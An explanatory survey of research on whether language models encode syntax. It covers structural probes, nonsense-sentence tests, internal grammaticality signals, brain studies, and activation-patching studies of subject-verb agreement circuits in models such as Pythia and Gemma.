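The structural probe learns whatever kind of tree the annotators used. Kulmizev and Nivre report a comparison of UD and surface-syntactic (SUD) trees across 13 languages, taken from *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used the distance probe to decide which words to link and the depth probe to decide which of the linked words was the head.

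On multilingual BERT, the UD probes were on average about 3 percentage points more accurate than the SUD probes in the seventh of the model's twelve layers, and 4 points on a weighted average of all layers. The gap varied widely between languages. The UD probes were ahead by ten points or more in the best layers for Italian and Japanese, while the SUD probes did better for Basque, Turkish and, to some extent, Finnish.

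BERT's apparent overall preference for UD may arise because a structural probe is better at flat trees. SUD trees are taller, with an average height of 5.9 links against 4.2 for UD trees, and the size of the preference was correlated with such differences in shape. Full parsers that the researchers trained on the two kinds of tree were almost equally accurate, at 89.9 and 89.6 percent, so SUD trees are not simply harder to learn.

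Many of the scores are close, which is a bigger problem for the definition. In Russian, the probes recovered 71 percent of UD links and 69 percent of SUD links from the same model. If readability were enough, BERT would have both trees for each sentence, one in which "keys" attaches to "are" and another in which it attaches to "table". This is not so strange, because the two analyses share most of their relations, and activations that encode one will make much of the other easy to recover. A defender of the definition can say that BERT encodes what the two trees have in common. But then the probe has not found a single tree for the sentence, and its score doesn't show whether the model treats "are" or "table" as the head.

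### What misleads the probes

Most studies report one average score over ordinary text, where many links join neighbouring words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, instead tested the structural and polar probes on 80,000 artificial sentences that separate distance from structure. They trained the probes on web text, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and then looked at whether they linked each subject to its verb. The sentences had three structures, each with up to three levels of nesting:

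- Prepositional phrases: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- Clauses inside clauses: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- Clauses at the end: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

A further set used adverbs to put distance between subject and verb without adding another noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves".

Distance did the most damage. With adverbs as filler, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from zero to one. Depth in the tree also mattered. In ordinary text, the probes did no better than the untransformed activations on links ten levels down. When the deepest subject and verb were adjacent, as with "fox" and "protects" above, the probes found that link more often than the shallower but longer ones. How predictable the words were made little difference, which is some evidence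 that the probes were not just picking up common word combinations. (Probes do worse, however, on sentences made of nonsense words.)

The researchers give "The keys to the cabinet are big" as a typical failure. The probe tends to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", and for sentences with one phrase like "to the cabinet", the wrong trees outnumbered the right ones. The definition therefore often gives the wrong tree for sentences almost identical to the running example, even though language models usually get the verb right.

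The probe made more errors when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The key to the cabinet is big". Language models, by contrast, predict the verb with more confidence when both nouns call for the same form. This suggests that at least some of the errors come from the probe rather than the model.

Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations. Links between neighbouring words dominate the training text, so the probe may have learned to favour them. The model may encode trees non-linearly, in which case a linear probe will distort them. Or the model may not represent these trees correctly.

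The failure was milder in BERT-large, which reads in both directions. In a left-to-right model, any sign of the link can appear only in the activations at the verb, which come too late to affect the choice between "are" and "is".

The probes still did far better than a baseline that links words only by how close together they are, which suggests that they capture more than word distance.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance

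If the trees that probes recover are the ones a model uses, models whose trees are easier to recover should be better at grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each: the structural probe, a variant with a constrained matrix, and a probe that predicts each word's head. They then compared the probes' accuracy on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs, with how often the model assigned those sentences a higher probability than their ungrammatical partners.

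The researchers also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. They used it to check whether a correlation might only reflect the general quality of a model's activations.

Across all of BLiMP, the structural probe's accuracy explained about 5 percent of the variation in models' scores, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.117). The head-word probe's accuracy explained none of it. On subject-verb agreement, models with higher structural-probe scores did slightly worse, though this was also well within chance. Probe accuracy correlated significantly only with performance on agreement between words like "themselves" and their antecedents, and only for two of the three probes. Even that may be a coincidence, since the control probe's accuracy correlated with performance on irregular word forms, which should be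 unrelated.

In a more direct test, Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult sets of minimal pairs and identified the single link that seems necessary for the right answer, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, finding that link and choosing the right sentence coincided only 40 to 60 percent of the time for most models. They also compared whole trees within each model. In only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets, at least five models had significantly better trees for the pairs they got right than for the pairs they got wrong.

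A regression on only thirty-two models could have missed a modest relationship. But the tests on single links and whole trees, which do not depend on comparing models, support the same conclusion. The controlled sentences suggest what may be the best explanation. If a probe misses the link between "keys" and "are" because "cabinet" is in the way, that failure is weak evidence about whether the model will choose the right verb. If that explanation is right, the results count against probe accuracy as a measure of grammatical ability, but leave open whether models use trees. Agarwal and colleagues could not test that because they did not intervene on any model.

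### What a readable tree is evidence for

Graichen and colleagues coded the outcomes of 147 published probing studies and found that 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information, but they warn that positive results are more likely to be published. Among the 56 studies that reported where probing worked best, the middle layers were the most common location. These studies typically found that syntax was easier to read from the middle layers but was also present in others.

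The probes' success rate also varied little across grammatical phenomena, whereas models' performance varies a great deal. If probes succeed about as often on phenomena that models handle badly as on those they handle well, their success cannot show that a model handles a phenomenon well. Researchers seem to have become more cautious about probing. After an influential critique of the method, the number of probing studies on models that read in both directions fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023.

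If a linear probe fails on a model with random weights but predicts the trees of new sentences better than word distance does, it shows that training has given related words regular geometric relations in the model's activations. A table of word pairs would not produce these relations. The probe also shows that the model's own matrices could extract this information.

A probe would score the same even if every later layer ignored the sentence tree, so showing that those layers use it requires an intervention. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 intervention by Tucker and colleagues that changed models' behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

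## Telling syntax apart from meaning and word frequency

Even if an intervention showed that a model uses the link between "keys" and "are", the link might not be grammatical. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" is the subject of "are", but at least two other things also favour the link. People leave keys on tables and hardly ever put cabinets there, and "keys are" is a more common sequence in English text than "cabinet are". Because ordinary sentences rarely separate grammar from meaning and word frequency, a definition of syntax has to explicitly include or exclude links that rest on either of these.

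### The autonomy of syntax

In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that whether a sentence is grammatical does not depend on whether it makes sense or whether speakers have heard it before. His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is nonsense, since nothing is both colorless and green and ideas do not sleep. Yet English speakers accept it as well formed and reject the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Probably nobody had used either string before, so speakers cannot be relying on sense or familiarity to judge them. Linguists call the idea that grammatical form can be specified without reference to meaning the autonomy of syntax.

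Chomsky also concluded that probability has nothing to do with grammaticality, but this conclusion has held up less well. In 2000, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira showed that a simple statistical model gave the first string about 200,000 times the probability of the second. The model sorted words into classes, so it could generalise to combinations it had never seen. The example therefore shows that a string can be grammatical without having occurred before, but not that grammaticality is unrelated to every kind of probability.

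Strictly, the thesis is only that the rules of syntax need not mention meaning. It is compatible with syntax affecting meaning, as it does in "I saw the man with the telescope", and it does not require a separate organ for grammar. Someone could accept it and still expect both people and networks to use every available clue when they analyse an actual sentence.

### Probing nonsense

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, turned Chomsky's idea into a test. They took English sentences that linguists had annotated with trees and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words, wherever they had one with the right grammatical form. Later researchers used real words that make no sense together. Applied to the running example, the two methods might give:

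- Invented words: "The florps to the dask are on the plim"
- Real words: "The answers to the sandwich are on the opinion"

The correct tree is the same as for the original, so a probe that reads only syntax should do equally well on all three.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two kinds of probe on the activations of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) for ordinary sentences, then tested them on sentences with invented words. The structural probe predicts distances in the tree, while the perceptron probe is trained to get the final tree right rather than each distance. All the scores fell on the invented words. The perceptron probe's share of correct links dropped by an average of 15.4 percentage points, although for BERT it remained 20.4 points above a baseline that used only each word and its position.

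The structural probe did worse. The researchers measured how well its distances correlated with the true ones and compared this with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

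These results show that the probes had been using more than syntax, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell decline to draw conclusions about the models. The probes may have learned to rely on meaning because it helped during training, even if the activations also encode syntax. Training the probes on nonsense would test this, but the researchers had only 1,361 invented words, too few for training. Alternatively, the models themselves may build poorer trees when the words mean nothing.

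Unfamiliarity is a third possible explanation, because a model has learned nothing about "florps". Invented words also remove some grammatical information along with the meaning. English speakers know that "devour" needs an object and "sleep" does not take one, but nobody knows this about an invented verb. Part of the drop may therefore come from the loss of this grammatical information.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, dealt with both problems by using real words in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. They replaced each content word with one that occurs elsewhere in the same grammatical surroundings, so a verb with an object is replaced by another verb that can have one. They also checked whether the results were grammatical, a weakness of earlier work. Raters accepted 78 percent of their English sentences, against 36 percent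 of those made with Gulordava and colleagues' 2018 method. The probes again did worse on nonsense sentences but kept most of their accuracy. The drop was larger for models that read from left to right than for those that read in both directions, and larger for finding links than for naming their type. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning.

In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak found a steeper decline with the structural probe on BERT. He replaced words with ones that seldom occur together, turning "The company is being acquired" into "The freezer is being adjourned". Over 500 sentences, the share of correct links fell from 76.4 to 52.4 percent. For 68 sentences that two human raters agreed had kept their structure, it fell from 78.2 to 56.6 percent. BERT knew all the words, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation.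 Accuracy fell more for links between two content words than for links to words like "the", as one would expect if meaning had helped the probe find them. But it also fell for links between "the" or "a" and a noun, which depend little on meaning.

Chervenak considers the fall larger than the one with invented words, where BERT's score dropped from 78.9 to 67.1. That comparison is unreliable because those earlier figures come from the perceptron probe and a different set of sentences.

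A lower score on nonsense sentences does not by itself show that a model lacks syntax, because people also have more trouble with nonsense. Arps and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues in which BERT and human participants made similar patterns of agreement errors in nonsense sentences, though BERT's accuracy generally fell further. A definition should therefore be based on how much structure survives, compared with people and with a baseline that has no syntax, and should not require the model's score to stay the same.

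Tests that don't use tree probes also give mixed results. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) measured whether reading one sentence makes a model assign a higher probability to another with the same structure. People show a similar effect even when the first sentence is nonsense. In models, a nonsensical first sentence such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" tended to make the next more probable whether or not the two shared a structure. The study infers that the encoding of structure is not fully independent of plausibility. By contrast, *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that disabling neurons identified using meaningful English also lowered accuracy on sentences of invented words, so both kinds of sentence seem to rely on some of the same neurons.

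### An internal signal of grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 instead looked inside models for a signal that a sentence is grammatical, as distinct from probable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two sentences about keys. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical but a common kind of slip. The other sentence, about a key too rusty to go into its keyhole, is grammatical, but few people will ever say it.

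Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. Deleting words, for example, turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his, Nelly?" They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the activations at the end of each sentence. They did this in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

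The probe was trained only on crudely damaged sentences, but it also detected subtler errors. On BLiMP's minimal pairs, it scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75 to 79 percent for the model's own probabilities (adjusted for length). Its advantage was larger when the sentences were not matched in pairs. On CoLA, a collection of examples from linguistics publications, the probe scored a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one roughly 75 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 to 69 percent for probability. On minimal pairs that test ellipsis, however, probability was more accurate than the probe in all six models.

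To check whether the probe was simply detecting odd sentences, the researchers tested it on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was substantially worse than probability at telling these sentences apart, as expected if it detects grammar. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47).

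Li and Kim used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the activations of grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of ungrammatical ones (μ₀) and took the difference:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · *x* is positive, where *x* is the sentence's activations after centring on zero. Such a probe has little capacity to learn the task on its own. Li and Kim counted it as successful if it beat a copy trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. They trained it on linguists' example sentences and tested it on BLiMP's 67 sets. It succeeded on 13 percent of the sets for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, and on 94 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

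The signal appears where the sentence becomes ungrammatical. In "These dogs likes to jump", the probe should detect no signal at "dogs", because the sentence could still continue correctly, but it should detect one at "likes". Li and Kim found this pattern, on average, in all 25 models.

One condition set probability against grammaticality by training the probe only on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on new sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Plausibility mattered slightly more. Probes trained on grammaticality sometimes also detected properties like truth or plausibility, but far less often (11 percent of cases) than they transferred from one grammatical contrast to another (56 percent). Removing the shared direction barely affected the detection of grammaticality.

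Both studies' controls measure probability over the whole sentence, so they might not rule out a signal that marks a single very unexpected word. One of Li and Kim's experiments counts against this explanation. All of its sentences were implausible and only half were also ungrammatical, yet the probe's accuracy was on average one point lower than on plausible sentences.

If the signal reflects grammaticality in general, it should also transfer across error types and languages. Li and Kim's probes usually succeeded when trained on one kind of error and tested on another, though they were more accurate when trained and tested on the same kind. Transfer between languages was less consistent. Probes trained on English and tested on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin lost little accuracy in two Llama models but a great deal in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues' English-trained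 probe did better than probability on most tests in six other languages, but not on Dutch minimal pairs, and probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

The probes were also only modestly accurate, despite the high success rates. In Li and Kim's five strongest models, they classified about 67 percent of English sentences correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A signal this weak could be one clue among several, and neither study intervened on the models to test whether they use it.

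The location is also unclear. Wang and colleagues found that a probe could work well using only about ten selected neurons, and they take this as a hint that grammaticality might be localised. But probes on randomly chosen neurons also worked to some extent, so the signal is spread widely, and the ten may just be neurons from which it is easy to read.

The main limitation of these probes in a search for syntax is that grammaticality is a property of a whole sentence. The probes treat syntax as a set of well-formed strings, and a model could mark "The keys to the cabinet is" as bad whether it used grammar R, grammar L or no trees at all. Li and Kim say that nobody has yet linked their boundary to syntactic structure. They also note that training text may include linguistics papers with labelled examples of bad sentences, and that a test with invented words has yet to be done.

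### Grammar, vocabulary and meaning as one system

Some linguists would say that these experiments try to separate things that belong together. In construction grammar and related theories, vocabulary and grammar form a continuum of pairings between form and meaning. The word "key" is a small pairing, and a sentence pattern is a larger, more abstract one. The pattern in "She gave him a key" means that something passes from one person to another. If these theories are right, a search for form alone has the wrong target, because meaning is part of each grammatical pattern.

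On this view, even nonsense sentences carry some meaning. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) used sentences like "She traded her the epicenter", which still suggests that something changed hands. It compared the activations at "traded" with those of four typical verbs, of which only one, a verb like "gave", fits the sentence pattern. If the matching verb is consistently the closest, the pattern has contributed a meaning that no single word supplied.

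Even agreement is not purely formal. English speakers say "Ten dollars is too much", with a plural noun and a singular verb, because they think of the money as one sum. A defender of autonomy can reply that "ten dollars" has a singular grammatical feature in this sentence and that the agreement rule refers only to that feature. This reply works, but it makes the autonomy thesis hard to refute, because a theorist can turn almost any influence of meaning into a feature. The dispute is then partly about where to draw the boundary between syntax and meaning, and researchers can draw it either way if they state their definition in advance.

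Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, provide some indirect evidence from newer models. They compared how similarly 16 models, including recent versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, arrange the same sentences in activation space. The arrangements were less similar when the sentences lost either their word meanings or their structure, so both contribute to the similarity. Changes to logical scope (what words like "not" and "all" apply to) reduced the similarity much more than the study's changes to hierarchical syntax did. This fits the view that structure matters largely through its effect on meaning. But these results are averages over whole sentences, which could easily hide a distinct syntactic component.

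### Syntax in the brain

The human brain is the best-studied system that certainly has syntax, and for many years neuroscientists searched it for a single area responsible for syntax. A popular candidate was part of Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. Fedorenko (2025), in *Neuroscience of Syntax*, reviews the evidence and concludes that no such area is known. Syntactic processing is spread over a network of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, and every part of that network also responds to word meaning.

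The basic experiment compares sentences with lists of unconnected words. All the brain areas in the network respond more strongly to sentences. They also respond more strongly to sentences of invented words than to lists of invented words, so they are sensitive to structure even when the words mean nothing. Recordings from electrodes inside the skull, which are more precise than scans, also show that the areas respond to both structure and word meaning. Damage to any part of the network leads to similar difficulties in understanding syntax.

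Language as a whole has its own network in the human brain. That network does not respond to other structured material, such as music or mathematics, and people with severe language loss can still reason. The methods can therefore detect a separation where one exists, which makes their failure to detect one for syntax more informative.

This question is still open. Damage to the rear temporal part of the brain's language network has longer-lasting effects than damage elsewhere, and some researchers argue that frontal areas handle the production of syntax and temporal areas its comprehension. Fedorenko replies that such studies do not separate language areas from neighbouring areas involved in articulation or speech perception. She accepts that single cells or small populations of cells might be selective for syntax but says there is no evidence of this yet. She also points out that in language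 models the same units process word meanings and build representations of sentences, which suggests that a language system can work well without doing the two in separate places.

An advocate of autonomy can accept all of this, because different functions can share the same place. A computer uses the same circuits to add up a budget and to check its spelling, though the two tasks follow different rules. In a neural network, one set of neurons can represent "plural subject" along one direction and "opens locks" along another. The evidence against a separate place for syntax therefore rules out only the crudest definition of "located", which requires syntax to have its own neurons.

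An advocate who gives this reply must show the difference in function in some other way. An intervention on a language model could do this. Changing the state for "plural subject" to singular should change the predicted verb from plural to singular after "The florps to the dask", just as it does after "The keys to the cabinet", and it should not affect what the model expects keys to open. If researchers could never change either the verb's number or these expectations without disturbing the other, whichever directions they chose, this would be good evidence that the model has no separate syntax to find.

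## Finding the components a model's grammar depends on

Interventions can also support a stricter definition of syntax than probes can. Syntax is then whatever internal structure the model uses to get grammar right, whether or not a linguist would recognise it. An unfamiliar pattern counts if changing it changes the model's grammar, but a syntax tree that a probe can read doesn't count if later layers don't use it.

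Only 19 percent of the studies in the review by Graichen and colleagues intervened on a model, and only those studies can provide evidence under this definition. The reviewers class 140 papers as mechanistic, and 79 percent of them report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, but the 140 include papers that only observe a model's components.

### Swapping activations between two sentences

The standard intervention is activation patching, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the same model. For the running example, they would be:

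1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save the activations of every component.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" and measure how strongly it prefers "is" to "are".
3. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" again, but replace one component's activations with the saved ones. Let the later layers compute as usual, and measure the preference again.

If the preference moves towards "are", the component carries information that depends on the subject and affects the verb. That information is probably whether the subject is plural, since the two inputs differ only in that. Repeating the last run for each attention head and each word position shows where the information travels.

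Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, turn the method into two scores. They start from the agreement gap, which for "The key to the cabinet" is

G = log(p(is) / p(are))

In a model with a billion parameters, the gap in favour of the correct verb averaged 3.48, so the correct verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Changing the number of the subject changed the gap to −3.48. A component's sufficiency is the share of this change that swapping its activations produces:

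Suff = (G(key) − G(swapped)) / (G(key) − G(keys))

A score of 100 percent means that swapping the component has the same effect as swapping the word. To measure necessity, the researchers replace the component's activations with their average over many sentences, which removes the information about this particular subject:

Nec = (G(key) − G(averaged)) / G(key)

Here 100 percent means that the model no longer prefers either verb. A component can be sufficient without being necessary if another component carries the same information.

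Ablation can replace activations with an average or set them to zero. Setting them to zero is simpler, but it can give later layers values that never occur in normal use, so some of the damage may come from these unusual values rather than from the missing information.

### A number signal shared by English and Spanish

Much of the recent work builds on a result in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024). They patched Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on English sentences in which a clause beginning with "that" separates the subject from the verb. In the early layers, only patching at the subject noun had a large effect. At layer 13, attention moved the information from the subject noun to the position where the model predicts the verb, and a single attention head in that layer had the largest effect.

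The head's outputs for singular and plural subjects differed mainly along one direction. A single neuron in the same layer responded to this difference. Positive values of the neuron made plural verbs such as "are" more probable, and negative values did the same for singular verbs such as "is".

The same head mattered most in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction they had found with English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model read Spanish ones. The predicted verbs switched from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction switched them from plural to singular. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same. They found a similar head in two other Gemma models, but in one of these the intervention completely reversed the prediction only when the subject was plural.

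This head spreads its attention over the sentence instead of concentrating on the subject. By the middle layers, information from the subject has already reached "that" and the verb after it, so the head may be getting the information from those words. A search for heads whose highest attention falls on the subject, as Marcolli's criterion suggests, would probably have missed this head and found a less influential one in layer 17.

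### How a circuit forms and shrinks during training

Yao and colleagues used the running example's template, "The key(s) to the cabinet", to follow agreement through training. They studied one Pythia model with a billion parameters and ten with 410 million, trained from different random starting points. Early on, all the models preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the smaller models got both members of a minimal pair right in a median of 96.9 percent of cases, but this fell to 91.7 percent by the end of training. The larger model fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent, and its remaining errors came from sentences in which the two nouns differ in number, like the running example.

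Although behaviour changed little after step 2,000, the circuit behind it kept changing. For each stage of training, the researchers estimated how many neurons at the subject's position were needed to reach at least 50 percent necessity and sufficiency. This number generally fell, though not steadily, until about halfway through training and then levelled off. In the larger model the estimate was 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, though 20 of the 21 were still among the 41. In two of the smaller models the estimate rose sharply after disturbances in training.

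The attention heads also changed. In the larger model, two heads in layer 15 at first carried the subject's number to the verb position. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and neurons that had worked with the main layer-15 head gradually switched to the new one. (It is head 7 of layer 13, as in Gemma 2B, but only by coincidence, since head numbers don't correspond across models.) None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

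From the finished larger model, the researchers built a circuit of 18 neurons and the layer-13 head. It works in three stages:

1. Ten neurons at "keys" respond strongly to plural subjects. They respond to singular ones about as weakly as to words that aren't nouns.
2. The head carries the result to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. One direction in the head's output, out of 256 dimensions, accounts for essentially all of its effect on agreement.
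3. Eight neurons at "cabinet" adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Some favour the correct form and others oppose it.

Swapping the whole circuit's activations moved the agreement gap from 3.48 to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83 percent. Averaging them left a gap of 0.76, a necessity of 78 percent. The researchers then tested the circuit on sentences they had not used to build it:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
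|---|---|---|
| Like "The keys to the cabinet are" | 78% | 83% |
| Like "The guards that like the cook are" | 86% | 89% |
| Like "The guards that the cook likes are" | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

This is unusually detailed evidence of how one model gets one rule right, though Yao and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They chose some of the neurons by hand, and another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. The circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb.

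A more serious limitation for the search for syntax is that the circuit doesn't explain how the model identifies the subject. The researchers specified the subject's position when they applied the method, and the subject is the first noun in all four constructed sentence types. Neurons that detect plurals would presumably respond to "cabinets" too, so they don't explain why the head picks up the number of "keys" and not that of "cabinet". The model could be using a syntax tree or the rule "match the first noun".

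The Wikipedia sentences are a better test because another noun may come before the subject in some of them. Patching could test directly whether the model uses structure, with a sentence such as "Among the papers the key to the drawers is hard to find". If it does, replacing the activations for "papers" with those for "paper" should barely change the number signal, but replacing those for "key" with those for "keys" should reverse it.

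### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Verbs, determiners and pronouns all show agreement in English. "Keys" takes "these" rather than "this", and "the guards hurt themselves" needs a plural pronoun. A model could handle each type of agreement with separate units or use some of the same units for all of them. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for shared units in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

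Researchers adapted the contrasts that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of minimal pairs, they recorded the absolute value of every unit at the last word of each sentence, where a unit is one of the numbers in the residual stream at one layer. They then used Welch's *t*-test to find the units whose absolute values were most reliably larger for the grammatical sentences than for the ungrammatical ones, and kept the top 1 percent for each set.

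The selection was stable. When the researchers split a set in half and repeated the search, 63 to 95 percent of the units were the same, depending on the set. With random labels the overlap was about 1 percent, as chance predicts. They then compared different sets:

| Kind of agreement | Overlap within the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these keys") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
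| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the guards… themselves") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

No unit was in the top 1 percent for all 67 sets. The most widely shared unit, found in a Gemma model, was in the top 1 percent for 52 of them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that models have no general units for syntax but do treat agreement as a category.

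The first conclusion is plausible, though a general mechanism could exist along directions that don't line up with single units. The second depends on what the shared units do. English agreement is mostly about number, so units that distinguish singular from plural would produce much of the same overlap even without a general mechanism for agreement.

Chinese classifiers can help separate these explanations. A Chinese noun needs a particular classifier after a numeral, a little like "sheets" in "two sheets of paper", and the choice depends on properties such as shape, not on number. In the Gemma model, the units for classifier agreement overlapped by 0.5 percent with those for other kinds of Chinese agreement and by 2.1 percent with those for phenomena that don't involve agreement. If the model had a general mechanism for agreement, the first figure should have been larger than the second.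 The result fits a shared number feature better, though it comes from a single model.

The results for Russian are less clear. Different kinds of agreement shared 22 to 26 percent of their units with one another, compared with 16 to 19 percent with other phenomena. Russian words agree in gender and case as well as number, so the overlap could come from several features or from something more general.

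A control for meaning also weakens the claim. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with words that changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 percent. They point out that this is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, but it is higher than the overlap between agreement and the rest of syntax. So the agreement units seem to respond partly to which words are in the sentence.

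### The same components in different languages

The Gemma model's agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by an average of 10 percent, and those for Chinese and English by 2.2 percent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues examined subject-verb agreement in 57 languages and found that pairs of languages with more similar grammars shared more units (a correlation of 0.46). Across a wider set of languages, the overlap ranged from zero for Tamil and Breton to 72 percent for Serbo-Croatian and Czech.

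In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads that five families of models use to conjugate verbs in 29 languages. Each prompt had the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", and the model had to supply the correct verb form. They patched heads between prompts with different pronouns, such as "I" and "she", to map which heads were important, then correlated these maps across languages. The models relied on similar heads for languages whose verbs change with person and number. The maps were less similar for languages whose verbs don't change, such as Chinese. English fell in between, and its maps were more like those of the conjugating languages in the third person singular, where the verb has to change.

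These results support a shared signal for person as well as number. They are weaker evidence about syntax. The prompt names the task and the verb, and the subject is a pronoun right next to the verb form, so a model can connect them without a syntax tree. Together with the reversed Spanish verbs, the results suggest that models reuse grammatical features across languages, but they don't show how a model selects the word that supplies the feature.

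### Rules about structure and rules about position

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* deals with structure more directly. It compares rules that occur in human languages with invented rules that refer only to word position, in English, Italian and Japanese versions. The English sentences include:

| Rule | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
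|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English statement | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| Ordinary English passive | a chapter is read by a woman | a chapter is read by woman a |
| Put "doesn't" in fifth place | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| Reverse the statement | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |

The test gave six models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, ten labelled examples of a rule and then a new sentence to answer "Yes" or "No" for. In English and Italian, the models were more accurate on the ordinary grammars than on the positional ones.

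To find the neurons behind these answers, the study approximated activation patching with a faster method. Patching every neuron separately would require a run for each. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (∂*m*/∂*z*)(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *m* is the model's preference for the right answer, *z* is the neuron's value for one sentence, and *z*′ is its value for the opposite sentence in the pair. The derivative measures how much *m* would change for a small change in *z*, and the difference between *z* and *z*′ is how far *z* would move.

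The top 1 percent of neurons overlapped more between two ordinary grammars than between an ordinary and a positional one. The researchers then ablated the selected neurons by replacing their activations with averages. Ablating either set hurt performance more on the type of grammar it was selected for than on the other type, and ablating random neurons did less harm. The pattern held for the Llama 3.1 models, Mistral and the larger of two Qwen models, but not for Llama 2 or the smaller Qwen model, and not consistently for Japanese.

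The models clearly use partly different neurons for the two kinds of task. This may be because they have dedicated machinery for hierarchical structure, or because ordinary sentences are familiar from training while a rule about the fifth word has to be worked out on the spot. The neurons for ordinary English grammar also mattered in the experiment with invented words, which makes familiarity a less likely explanation, although the models' accuracy there was closer to chance.

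A more basic problem is that a model may not need a syntax tree to judge the test sentences. "A woman reads chapter a" is ungrammatical, for example, but a model can detect this from the final "a". In all the English examples the study gives, for both kinds of rule, the last word is enough to tell right from wrong. The selected neurons might therefore respond to word sequences that never occur in English, which a table of word pairs could also detect. A better test would use sentences on which a structural rule and a positional rule give different results, such as "Is the man who is tall happy?", and look for neurons whose ablation makes the model switch from one rule to the other.

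### Whether ablation harms only grammar

A component counts as part of a model's syntax only if ablating it harms the model's grammar and leaves most of its other abilities intact. Without the second condition, the definition would also include components that recognise the word "keys" or that the whole model needs to work. For example, Yao and colleagues left the first layer's neurons out of their analysis because ablating them damaged the model as a whole.

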